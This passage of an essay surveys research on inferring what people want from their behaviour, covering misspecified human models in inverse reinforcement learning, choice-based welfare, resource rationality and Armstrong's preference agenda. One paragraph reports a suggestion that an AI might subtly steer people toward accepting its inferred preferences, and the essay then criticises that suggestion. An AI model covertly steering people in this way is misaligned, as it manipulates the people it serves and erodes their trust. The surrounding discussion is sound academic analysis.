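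Wrong assumptions about what a person knows can also lead to wrong estimates of what they want. Someone who walks to a cafe after it has closed seems to have wanted a walk if the overseer assumes they knew the opening hours. Someone who keeps forgetting their password might seem to enjoy resetting it if the overseer assumes they remember it.

In these cases the overseer's model is clearly wrong. A better model would still be slightly wrong, so an overseer needs to know how fast the damage shrinks as the model improves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this mathematically. Let f be the planner that the overseer assumes, g the person's actual planner and R* what the person wants. The overseer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R that explains it under its own model, so that

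f(R) = g(R*)

The overseer's method tolerates the error in its model, up to a limit ε, if every R it could infer this way is within ε of R*.

The answer then depends on how we measure the distance between reward functions. Comparing them number by number can mislead, because R and 1,000R are far apart but represent the same wants, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close but represent opposite wants. Skalse and Abate instead remove the differences that never affect which policy is better, scale both reward functions to the same size, and take half of the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

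They conclude that, by this measure, "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". Suppose the commuter is nearly indifferent and values buying a doughnut only 0.004 more than walking past. With a β of 1, they buy one on 50.1% of evenings. If a small habit that the model leaves out lowers this to 49.9%, the overseer infers a value of −0.004, and the distance between the true and inferred wants jumps from 0 to 1. A commuter who hardly cares has very little at stake, so this error is less alarming than it sounds. It would matter more if an AI used the same inference to decide what a whole city eats.

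Other errors reverse an overseer's advice when the choice matters a lot. Suppose again that the commuter buys on 73% of evenings and that each doughnut makes the next day worse by 2. The doughnut's immediate payoff u and the discount factor γ then satisfy u − 2γ = 1. Suppose the overseer regards the discounting as a mistake and wants to count tomorrow in full, so it values a doughnut at u − 2. If it assumes that γ is 0.95, it finds that u is 2.9 and a doughnut is worth 0.9, so the assistant should reserve one. A γ of 0.3 also fits the purchases perfectly, but if that is the true value, u is 1.6 and a doughnut is worth −0.4, so the assistant should choose another street.

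*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that estimates of what people want can be badly wrong however close the assumed model of their behavior is to the truth. The theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much sugar to put in coffee. For any assumed model and any record of choices, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as we like and would be likely to produce that record, but for whom the estimate's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

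For example, suppose we watch someone take 0.9 of a spoonful of sugar and conclude that they like sweet coffee. They might like it almost bitter but have an odd attraction to exactly 0.9 of a spoonful. This quirk affects such a narrow range of amounts that a model without it still gets the overall probabilities nearly right. But the choice we happened to see falls in that range, so the model misleads us about how sweet they like their coffee.

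Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, and that seems fair, because the quirk has to match the observed data. They also give a condition that rules them out. Roughly, as a person's liking for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, then liking chocolate even more should never make them switch to vanilla. The formal version is called strong log-concavity, and under it

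average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where the error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c is larger when changes in what people want show up more sharply in what they do. A model error of 0.01 with a c of 1 limits the squared error to 0.02. If c is 0.01, the limit is 2, which means nothing for a quantity known to lie between 0 and 1. Improving the model always tightens the limit, but the limit may be too loose to be useful.

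The same is true of their formula for short-sightedness, which gives an upper limit on the model error when the overseer has the discount factor wrong. For a person with two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 that the overseer assumes is 0.95, the formula allows a model error of up to 40. So the case for optimism rests mainly on the experiments, where errors in the reward stayed small when errors in the model were small.

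In one of those experiments, ten real people steered a simulated spacecraft toward a landing pad. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the overseer a series of models, ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself, and had it infer where the pad was. The error in the inferred location shrank as the model got closer to the human policy, with no sign of a sudden failure.

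This is some evidence that the contrived cases are rare. But the overseer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew from the start that people were trying to land on it. Their mathematical results also assume that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and found a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

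Apart from these ten pilots, almost all the evidence on misspecification comes from simulated people, so the errors tested so far are mostly ones that researchers thought to include.

More data does not help with a wrong model. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the overseer choose the environments in which a simulated expert demonstrates a task. They first assume that the expert is rational apart from a known amount of noise. They then consider an expert whose behavior fits a slightly different reward function from the true one, such as a person who is a little mistaken about the goal. Leaving out constant factors, the loss from acting on the inferred reward function is at most

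error from limited data + the expert's own loss

With ten times as many demonstrations, the first term falls to roughly a tenth, but the second stays the same. In their words, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

The bias can be small when the overseer is wrong only about how noisy the expert is. The bound on the bias then grows with the square of the error, so the bound for a 10% error is one twenty-fifth of the bound for a 50% error. But even then, the result guarantees only that the overseer will do about as well as the expert, which it could have done by copying the expert. The result also covers only experts who act as if they were pursuing nearly the right goal. It doesn't cover a weak-willed commuter who wants to eat well but buys a doughnut every evening, because they act as if they were pursuing the opposite goal.

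### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

With the right model, a person's mistakes can help show what they want. Chan and colleagues found that irrational people often reveal more about what they want than rational people do, although the researchers had expected rational people to reveal the most.

The paper's simplest proof involves one choice between two actions. Suppose buying a doughnut is worth 1, 2 or 3 more to the commuter than walking past. A perfectly rational commuter buys one every evening in all three cases, so the overseer never learns how much the commuter likes doughnuts. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with a β of 1 sometimes walks past by mistake, but does so less often when the doughnut is worth more.

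| How much more a doughnut is worth | Rational commuter buys | Boltzmann-rational commuter buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% |

After enough evenings, the overseer can work out the value from the rate of slips, but only if β is known, since a β of 2 and a value of 1 would also give 88%. Knowing the value helps if circumstances change, for example if the bakery raises its prices and the assistant has to decide whether a doughnut is still worth buying.

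Systematic biases can have the same effect. In another of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver wants to keep up speed while moving into a lane with two slower cars in it, and the overseer tries to infer which of four weights the driver gives to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges between them if speed matters little, but tries to overtake by going off the road if it matters a lot. The overseer typically gave the true weight a probability of about 25% after watching the driver who plans seven steps ahead, which is no better than chance, and about 50% after watching the one who plans three steps ahead.

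Chan and colleagues also simulated many small random environments. Every type of irrationality they tried there, except loss aversion, had some strength at which it revealed more about what people want than rationality did. Many types revealed less at other strengths, especially extreme ones.

All of this assumes that the overseer knows the bias. When it treated people with other biases as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An overseer that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward is almost as good as the large one.

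An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually worked better than treating errors as random noise, and so did modeling one kind of short-sightedness as another. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the bias would be known because it was taught. With the commuter, the overseer would first have to establish that buying the doughnuts reflects a bias, and until then it can't learn anything more from the purchases.

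### Acting on several models at once

An overseer that can't tell which model is right could keep several and be careful where they disagree. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider someone who says they want avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from statements will infer that the person wants toast, while one that learns from choices will infer cake, and both inferences may be very confident even though at least one must be wrong.

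The standard way to combine two sources of evidence is to multiply their probabilities, but this works badly when one source rests on a false model. Suppose that, starting from equal probabilities for toast, cake and soup, the statements alone would give toast 0.959, cake 0.001 and soup 0.04, and the choices alone would give the same figures with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying and rescaling gives soup about 45%, and toast and cake about 27% each. Soup comes out ahead because it is unlikely on both sources, while toast and cake are each nearly ruled out by one of them.

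Averaging the two reward functions avoids this but can hide the disagreement. In another of their examples, an assistant must book one of four flights: 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 or 1 hour for $9. The traveler asked for the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The reward function based on the request subtracts 1 for each dollar and 9 for each hour, and the one based on past choices subtracts 9 for each dollar and 1 for each hour. The 1-hour flight scores highest on the first, and the 9-hour flight scores highest on the second. The 5-hour flight scores highest on their average, although it is not the best flight under either function, and the average gives the assistant no reason to ask the traveler. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer that the assistant keep a range of possible reward functions, see that any of the four flights might be best, and check with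 the traveler before booking.

When the assistant can't ask yet, it can try to avoid steps that would rule out something the person might want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One source gives cake a value of 3, the other gives toast a value of 3, and both give pasta a value of 1. If one of the sources is right, the assistant should make dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. But if each source may be wrong about a different food, the person might want neither cake nor toast, and the assistant should leave the flour alone in case they want pasta. So a cautious assistant still needs an assumption about how its models are likely to be wrong.

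The proposed method simulates the behavior that each of two reward functions would lead to, mixes the two kinds of behavior in varying proportions, and keeps the reward functions that would explain the mixtures. An assistant that follows any reward function it keeps does no worse, on average, than it would by following the worse of the original two. This guarantee is modest, and it is of very little use if both original reward functions are badly wrong. If they are wrong in the same way, they don't conflict, so the assistant has no reason to be careful.

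Caution also has a drawback. In the kitchen, the assistant sometimes did nothing even when making dough would have kept both options open. If the commuter's assistant does nothing whenever its models disagree, the commuter takes the usual street out of habit and buys a doughnut. A commuter who likes doughnuts loses nothing from the assistant's waiting unless the bakery sells out, but one who wants to eat well loses 1, the same as with no assistant.

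## Which assumptions about rationality could break the tie?

To do better than the cautious assistant, an overseer has to use a normative assumption to favor one account of the commuter over others that predict the same purchases. For example, the overseer might favor the perceptive friend's account over the same account with both signs reversed. Since the accounts agree about every purchase, nothing the commuter does can support the assumption or count against it.

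Many claims about human nature combine a normative assumption with a testable prediction. "People abandon their good intentions when temptation is near" predicts that people will reverse certain plans, which observation could disprove. But no number of reversals would establish the normative assumption that the original intentions were good.

Economists need such assumptions even when they take people to be perfectly rational. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine someone whose happiness depends on the options available as well as on the option they choose. From best to worst, this person ranks:

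1. death, with no alternative
2. cake, when they could have had death
3. death, when they could have had cake

Suppose someone always chooses cake over death, yet would be happiest if someone else imposed death on them. Asking them to choose between a menu with both options and a menu with only death doesn't help, because cake is still available while they are choosing. We rule this case out by common sense. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that any behavior is consistent with any claim about which circumstances are good for a person, even if the person is rational. So we have no reason to reject an assumption just because behavior can't refute it. We can still ask which accounts it excludes, and whether it gives sensible answers in cases where we already know the answer.

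### Charity

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson studied a similar problem by imagining an interpreter among people whose language nobody else knows. Suppose someone points at a rabbit and uses a word that the interpreter had taken to mean "hare". The word might also cover rabbits, or the speaker might have mistaken this animal for a hare. What people say depends on what their words mean and what they believe, just as what they buy depends on what they want and how they choose. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which is to interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought an interpreter had no alternative, because if all of a creature's beliefs seemed false, we would have little reason to think it had any.

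David Lewis extended this approach to wants in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about Karl's brain, and asks what they imply about Karl's beliefs, desires and language. Lewis proposes six constraints. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis also calls charity, is that Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would in his place. The others mainly concern language. For example, people's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say.

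The demand for good reasons excludes the indifferent pair, because a commuter who wants nothing has no reason to enter a bakery, and the reversed account, in which the commuter's desires are reasons against nearly everything they do. But it favors the greedy pair, which supplies a perfect reason for every action, including leaving the umbrella on the train. Only charity about desires excludes that pair, since hardly anyone in the commuter's place would want to lose an umbrella. An interpreter has to balance the two constraints, because interpreting people as more rational can mean attributing stranger desires to them.

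The two explanations for eating the doughnut are about equally plausible, because we can easily imagine either wanting one every evening or wanting to eat well and giving in. Davidson himself argued that people can be weak-willed, acting for one reason while judging that they have better reason to do something else.

Lewis accepted that the standard is the interpreter's own opinion of what Karl ought to want, so a pastry chef and a dietitian could both apply it correctly to the commuter and disagree. He also doubted that two very different interpretations could ever satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he held, that would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that behavior and simplicity leave some constraints out, which is close to their own conclusion. An overseer would still have to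 find the missing constraints.

### Predicting someone and serving them

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more practical argument, that treating something as rational is justified if doing so predicts its behavior well. He called this the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict a chess program much more easily by assuming that it is trying to win than by tracing its circuits.

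Armstrong points out that an overseer takes a stance for a different purpose, to learn what someone wants in order to serve them. The friend's account and the reversed account pass Dennett's test equally well, but they would lead an assistant to do opposite things.

Armstrong thinks we tend to confuse predicting people with working out their goals because our minds do both in the same way. We predict other people partly by imagining ourselves in their place, which also gives us an opinion about their goals. This habit comes so easily that people once applied it to the weather and concluded that thunder was an angry god. That explanation feels simpler to us than electromagnetism, but it is far more complicated. An AI without our habits of empathy could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

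One commenter thought the negation result was too abstract. Even if a planner-reward pair and its negation are equally simple, the commenter wrote, a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes might be simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes but reliably does the opposite of what would achieve them. Armstrong replied that saying a person has certain preferences is an interpretation of that person, not a fact about the world. A weaker claim would have been enough to answer the objection. The two people would behave identically, so any difference in simplicity would have to come from how their brains work, which an overseer can't learn from behavior alone.

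### Respecting choices, with exceptions

Some economists try to avoid talking about hidden wants. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They count only the choices we have decided to take guidance from, which they call the welfare-relevant domain.

Suppose someone picks a doughnut over a muffin, a muffin over an apple, and an apple over a doughnut, but picks the doughnut when offered all three. By this rule, the doughnut is better than the muffin and the muffin is better than the apple. The rule doesn't rank the doughnut against the apple, because the person has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle if the domain includes a choice from every finite menu. They also prove that it ranks as many options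 as any rule can without overruling some choice in the domain.

The rule gives no answer when choices conflict, as when someone picks the healthy option a day ahead and the other one when the time comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is made away from temptation, while others trust the later one because they think we properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of us. Bernheim and Rangel write that "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Letting the person choose which of their choices should count doesn't help either. They would have to make that choice in advance too, and whether choices made in advance are reliable is the point in dispute. Asking them to choose which of those choices to trust would raise the same problem again.

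More data can make matters worse, because an additional choice can create a conflict between two options but can never resolve one that already exists. An overseer that knows the commuter's complete policy also knows what the commuter would do when drunk, threatened or hypnotized, and would find that the commuter rejects almost every option in some situation. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices across all conceivable situations might be almost useless as a guide, so the results depend heavily on which choices we leave out.

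They suggest leaving out choices that people make while misunderstanding their options, such as when an American visitor to Britain looks only to the left and steps into traffic coming from the right. They define a mistake as a choice made under such a misunderstanding that conflicts with what the person chooses when they understand the situation. Forgetting the umbrella counts as a mistake under this rule, because the commuter isn't attending to the option of picking it up. The rule also excludes the reversed account, since it treats whatever people consistently choose when they understand their options as good for them.

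Detecting misunderstandings is difficult even in a laboratory. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting them, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In some of these decisions, participants chose between a sure sum and a gamble with a $30 prize. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would have taken the sure sum half the time, but participants took it 74% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether this caution was an error.

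The researchers first asked participants to fill in a table of the odds and prizes. People who filled it in correctly were slightly more cautious than those who didn't, so misunderstanding the odds did not explain the caution. The researchers then found the same pattern in similar problems without any risk, where it would clearly be an error. This suggested that the caution was an error too, but the test was unreliable because many people had mistaken the riskless problems for risky ones. A third method, based on how confident people felt in their choices, instead linked error with a lack of caution. It was also unreliable, because low confidence often meant only that someone didn't know how a gamble would turn out. The table was more trustworthy, but in the riskless problems it failed to detect many choices that were plainly wrong.

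Bernheim and colleagues also consider the claim that people who drink sugary drinks give "too little weight" to their health. We could support this claim by showing that they never think about their health or that they underestimate the risks. But if someone with a sugary drink, or a commuter with a doughnut, knows all the consequences and still thinks it's worth it, no further fact could prove them wrong.

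### Finding mistakes with bets

Kőszegi and Rabin are more optimistic about finding mistakes in behavior. Their method in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) starts with an assumption almost nobody would dispute, such as that people prefer more money to less however a coin lands. Suppose we offer someone a choice between two bets on a fair coin. A bet on tails gives them a 45% chance of winning a dollar if the coin lands tails, and a bet on heads gives them a 55% chance if it lands heads. Someone who bets on tails must think that tails has a probability above 55%. If they do this after six heads in a row, and bet on heads after six tails, they seem to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a streak of one side makes the other side more likely on the next flip.

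Knowing about this mistake helps us infer other preferences. After six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. They think tails is more likely, so they must prefer blueberries. Alternatively, they might just enjoy betting on a change, which would explain the bets equally well. Kőszegi and Rabin reject that explanation because they find it silly and because we couldn't use it to learn which berries the person prefers.

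To apply the method to the commuter, we could invite them each Monday to bet on whether they will buy a doughnut on Friday. If they keep betting that they won't, and losing, they are wrong about their own future behavior. But this doesn't show that buying the doughnut is the mistake, since on Monday they may have underestimated how much they would enjoy it.

Kőszegi and Rabin describe a problem similar to the assistant's choice of street. Someone might be happier where there is no candy, yet never choose to go there because that would mean admitting that they can't resist it. In the bakery example, such a commuter keeps to the usual street and buys doughnuts, just like a commuter who isn't troubled by temptation. If the assistant arranged a detour, it would please the first commuter but deprive the second of a doughnut.

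### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the project of working out what people would have chosen without their errors. They argue that economists who do this picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell and blame errors on the shell, but never explain how the agent inside is supposed to think.

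In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, over something healthy, such as an apple, than those who chose just after lunch. This was true even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when people choose seems a poor reason to eat one snack rather than another a week later, so their choices look irrational. But that doesn't tell us whether the apple or the Mars bar was the error, because being full after lunch could bias a choice, as hunger could.

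Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Snacks have no such ranking. They also discuss a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake, and the parent doesn't pretend to be carrying out the child's own wishes.

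This objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which leaves conflicting choices unranked and makes no claim about an inner agent. It applies once someone discards the bakery purchase because the smell "distorted" the commuter's judgment, since they then have to explain what an undistorted judgment would be. One could reply that a person's true preferences vary with the circumstances, so the commuter truly wants a doughnut when hungry but not after lunch. This reply doesn't require an inner agent, but the assistant would still have to decide which preference to serve.

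### Mistakes as a way of saving thought

Under another approach, many apparent errors are not errors once we count the cost of thinking. According to resource rationality, people use the decision procedure h that maximizes

expected reward from using h − cost of running h

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends resource rationality as a starting assumption about planners. It gives habits as an example of resource rationality, since a habit saves the effort of making a new plan every time. The paper suggests that this assumption, unlike a preference for simplicity, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

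They don't prove this, but it is plausible for the reversed account. Someone who always picks the worst option has to compare the options just as carefully as someone who always picks the best. Tossing a coin would take less thought and give better results, so nobody using limited thought well would always pick the worst. The indifferent pair also fails, because a commuter who wants nothing has no reason to spend effort getting to the bakery. The greedy pair survives, because a commuter who wants to do exactly what they do is already succeeding.

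But any behavior is resource-rational under some set of costs. Suppose the commuter wants to eat well, so that walking past is worth 1 and buying is worth 0. If resisting the smell costs 1.2, buying is the best they can do. If it costs 0.8, buying is a mistake. More generally, if we assign no cost to the procedure that produces a policy and a prohibitive cost to all the others, that policy is resource-rational for any reward function. This is the same result as Theorem 1, with costs in place of the planner.

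An overseer therefore needs a separate measure of the effort and discomfort a decision involves. It could time people's decisions, or see how performance drops as a task gets harder. These methods work best for mental effort, such as doing arithmetic. The discomfort of walking past a bakery is harder to classify, because the commuter may want to eat well and find self-control difficult, or may want the doughnut and be disappointed to go without it.

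Armstrong and Mindermann had another reason to doubt this approach. Many biases might be good uses of limited thought in the environment where humans evolved, but working this out seems extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that our goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case".

Resource rationality does clarify how a shortcut can be sensible for the person who takes it even if someone who can reason with less effort could improve on it, as Bernheim and colleagues point out. The commuter might be right not to spend every evening fighting temptation, but an assistant could still help by choosing a route that avoids it.

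Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. This would favor a meal plan that took half an hour over a purchase that took ten seconds. But people also decide quickly when one option is obviously better, so the speed of the purchase could equally mean that the commuter loves doughnuts.

### Building preferences from mental models

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that defines preferences by what happens in people's heads. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison that someone makes in their mental model of a situation, changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Examples are "I wish I were rich rather than poor" and "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged". Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption that nothing forces us to make.

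The definition avoids the theorem because two people with the same policy can have different mental models. It also rules out all the degenerate pairs, since nobody imagines losing an umbrella and considers it an improvement. But the overseer must then learn about mental models, either from evidence about the brain or from what people say.

People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so most of the data would come from hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants these to be short, because a long series of questions could create new preferences. The overseer would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, weight them by strength and add them up. It would also account for meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as wanting to be more generous. Preferences that rest on false beliefs would not count, so a commuter who wants a doughnut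 only because they wrongly think it helps them sleep would be treated as not wanting one. Cruel or selfish preferences would still count.

The result can depend on details of the procedure. Suppose the commuter's liking for doughnuts has a weight of 3 and their concern for their health has a weight of 2, but they also wish they cared less about sweets. If this wish halves the weight of the liking to 1.5, health outweighs it. If the wish reduces the weight by only a quarter, to 2.25, the liking still outweighs health. Armstrong admits that there are many such arbitrary choices. He hopes that any reasonable set of them would give an adequate result, and puts the chance that this route could lead to a safe AI at 10% or a little more.

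One reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend such a preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. He also worried that people would reject the result, because few of us like a machine telling us what we really want. He suggested that the AI might subtly steer people toward accepting it, if we were confident that the result was safe. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the AI less, which seems right. Such steering would also undermine the agenda's efforts to avoid creating preferences while measuring them.

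The most basic reply was that people have no true preferences for the AI to recover. One reader argued that a person is a collection of atoms and has preferences only according to some model of that person. On this view, once we have chosen a model and a procedure, the AI has nothing else to check its answer against, so we should try to model people as they would want to be modeled. Armstrong preferred to say that people have inconsistent preferences and that the AI should look for a good approximation to them. Even so, he describes the final utility function as something we construct rather than discover.

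Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar view from psychology. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons as the need arises, and that sometimes the values don't produce a ranking. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may neither prefer one country nor be indifferent between them. If the commuter's values leave doughnuts unranked in this way, we can't define the regret of a purchase until someone has chosen how to complete the ranking. Some constructions are still worse than others, since one in which the commuter wants to lose umbrellas would contradict almost every comparison they make.

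### Four verdicts on one doughnut

Suppose the commuter knows exactly what is in a doughnut and buys one every evening. They choose fruit when they order food a week ahead, say they want to eat well, and wish they cared less about sweets. The four approaches would then lead the assistant to different conclusions.

| Approach | What the assistant should do | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Unclear, since either the purchase is a lapse or the remark is insincere | How we weigh sensible action against sincere speech |
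| Respecting choices | No guidance, since the choices conflict | Evidence that the commuter misjudges their options at the bakery |
| Resource rationality | Choose another street, though the purchase may not be a mistake | Evidence that the commuter decides quickly because the choice is easy |
| Mental models | Choose another street on most evenings, perhaps with a weekly doughnut as a compromise | A stronger liking for doughnuts, or a weaker wish to care less about sweets |

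The table omits the reversed account because all four approaches exclude it, each with a single general claim about people that few would dispute. The original dispute remains, over whether the commuter likes doughnuts or can't resist them, and each approach has a setting that determines the answer. A designer decides the answer by discarding the choices made at the bakery, or by treating the discomfort of resisting as a burden and not a want.

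Designers can avoid this by fixing the setting on other cases first. For example, assuming that people's liking for money doesn't depend on coin flips can reveal that someone prefers blueberries, even though the assumption has nothing to do with fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an overseer learn the rest from data. The alternative is to add an exception whenever an answer looks wrong. Armstrong warns that the resulting list covers only the problems its designers thought of, and that an AI can't extend it to new cases without the reasons behind the exceptions.

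For doughnuts, we would have to learn from the other cases how much discomfort to count as a failure of self-control in people who fully understand their options. Coin flips and energy tariffs can't show us that, because they only reveal mistakes about facts.

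## Can people's own reports settle what is a mistake?

Asking the commuter whether buying a doughnut was a mistake helps only if the overseer assumes that some of what people say is true. The commuter's answers are part of their policy, so Theorem 1 applies to them just as it does to the purchases.

### Trusting stated regret

The first such assumption Armstrong suggested was that stated regret is accurate. Regret here means the ordinary feeling, not the value lost through a poor policy. Suppose the commuter eats a doughnut every evening and then says "I wish I hadn't". People can value saying something whether or not it is true, so at least four accounts fit both the eating and the remark.

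| What the commuter wants | What they want to say | How they choose | Is the remark true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts | "I wish I hadn't" | Well | No |
| To eat well | "I wish I hadn't" | Well, except at the bakery | Yes |
| To eat well | Nothing | Always picks the worst option | Yes |
| Doughnuts | Nothing | Aims at the opposite of what they want, except at the bakery | No |

If stated regret is accurate, the commuter doesn't want doughnuts, and the assistant should choose another street. One absurd account remains possible, in which the commuter wants to eat well and to keep quiet about it, but fails at both. Armstrong found that the same kind of account remained possible in a similar example about gifts.

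More observations can make this account less likely. Suppose the commuter also takes the express train and says they are glad they did. If that remark is also true, they chose well on the train. The absurd account now requires a planner that works on trains but fails at the bakery and in conversation. That planner takes longer to describe than one that fails only at the bakery. Simplicity gave no reason to prefer an account over its reversal before, but it can help once the remarks have established which outcomes the commuter wants.

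But people also express regret and pleasure out of politeness, as when they thank a formal relative for a present, so the overseer has to describe when such remarks are sincere. The longer that description gets, the less simplicity helps to choose between accounts of the commuter, because almost any account can be made to fit with enough exceptions. Some people also regret whatever they choose. An assistant that only tried to prevent stated regret could succeed by hiding the doughnut's calorie count.

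### Asking about everything else

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong asks why an overseer should listen only to regret when it could ask people about anything. One reason is that people lie and deceive themselves. Engineers could train an AI to discount such answers using examples that people have labeled honest or dishonest, but those labels are also human reports. A commuter who can be wrong about doughnuts can also be wrong about whether their answers are honest. If other people do the labeling, they use their own biases to judge the commuter's. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people are partly blind to their own biases, so they can't easily check themselves either.

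Armstrong then considers how we decide that something is a bias in the first place. Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch is not irrational, because we think the time of day matters. We call a change in behavior irrational when we think that whatever caused it shouldn't matter. Armstrong compares three cases in which a buyer's offer depends on something other than the product:

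- The buyer has just heard a high random number or a low one.
- The seller has complimented the buyer or insulted them.
- The seller has complimented or insulted the buyer, and the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

Armstrong classes the first as a bias, the second as somewhere in between, and the third as perfectly rational. The pattern of offers could be identical in all three. We judge them differently because we believe that people care about insults and reputation but not about random numbers. A reader made the same point about people who lose money by trading in circles, since someone who enjoyed the trading would just be paying for entertainment.

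Armstrong proposes teaching an AI to recognize the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before it interprets their answers. The AI might then treat the commuter's shame about doughnuts as part of a larger concern with health, and a dislike of odd-numbered seats as a quirk. He concedes that the AI would still be learning from human answers, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. He expects this method to be more stable than learning from answers alone, but offers no experiment.

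### People who correct themselves

The statistician Leonard Savage famously disowned one of his own choices. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave him two problems like these, in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

1. Take $1 million whatever the ticket, or take $5 million on 10 tickets, $1 million on 89 and nothing on 1.
2. Take $1 million on 11 tickets, or take $5 million on 10.

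Many people take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of five million in the second. But the two problems differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay. Within each problem, those tickets pay the same whichever option you take, so under Savage's own theory those tickets shouldn't affect the choice. Savage broke this rule himself, thought about it, changed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

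Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of consistent choice. For each rule, people could have the experimenters apply it for them or make the choice themselves, and their answers could affect their pay. About 85% chose the rule. Only about 10% chose rules that required the opposite, so people weren't just accepting any rule they were shown.

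The same people then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected to make violations likely. People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't endorsed it, so endorsing a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. When someone had broken a rule they endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them change the lottery choice, drop the rule, or leave both alone. Across 468 conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

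| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choice to fit | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Make the same choice when the same options come up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Pick the lottery with the better odds | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If you pick A over B, still do so when each is mixed with the same third lottery | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
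| Don't let a part that both lotteries share affect the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |

The remaining cases mostly involved people who changed their lottery choices but still broke the rule.

The "better odds" rule was the most popular, with 90% endorsing it, yet people left about half of their violations of it unchanged. They had no obvious reason to want worse odds of winning money, so perhaps they didn't understand the explanation or were tired of revising. If so, an overseer can't assume that people who leave a choice unchanged stand by it.

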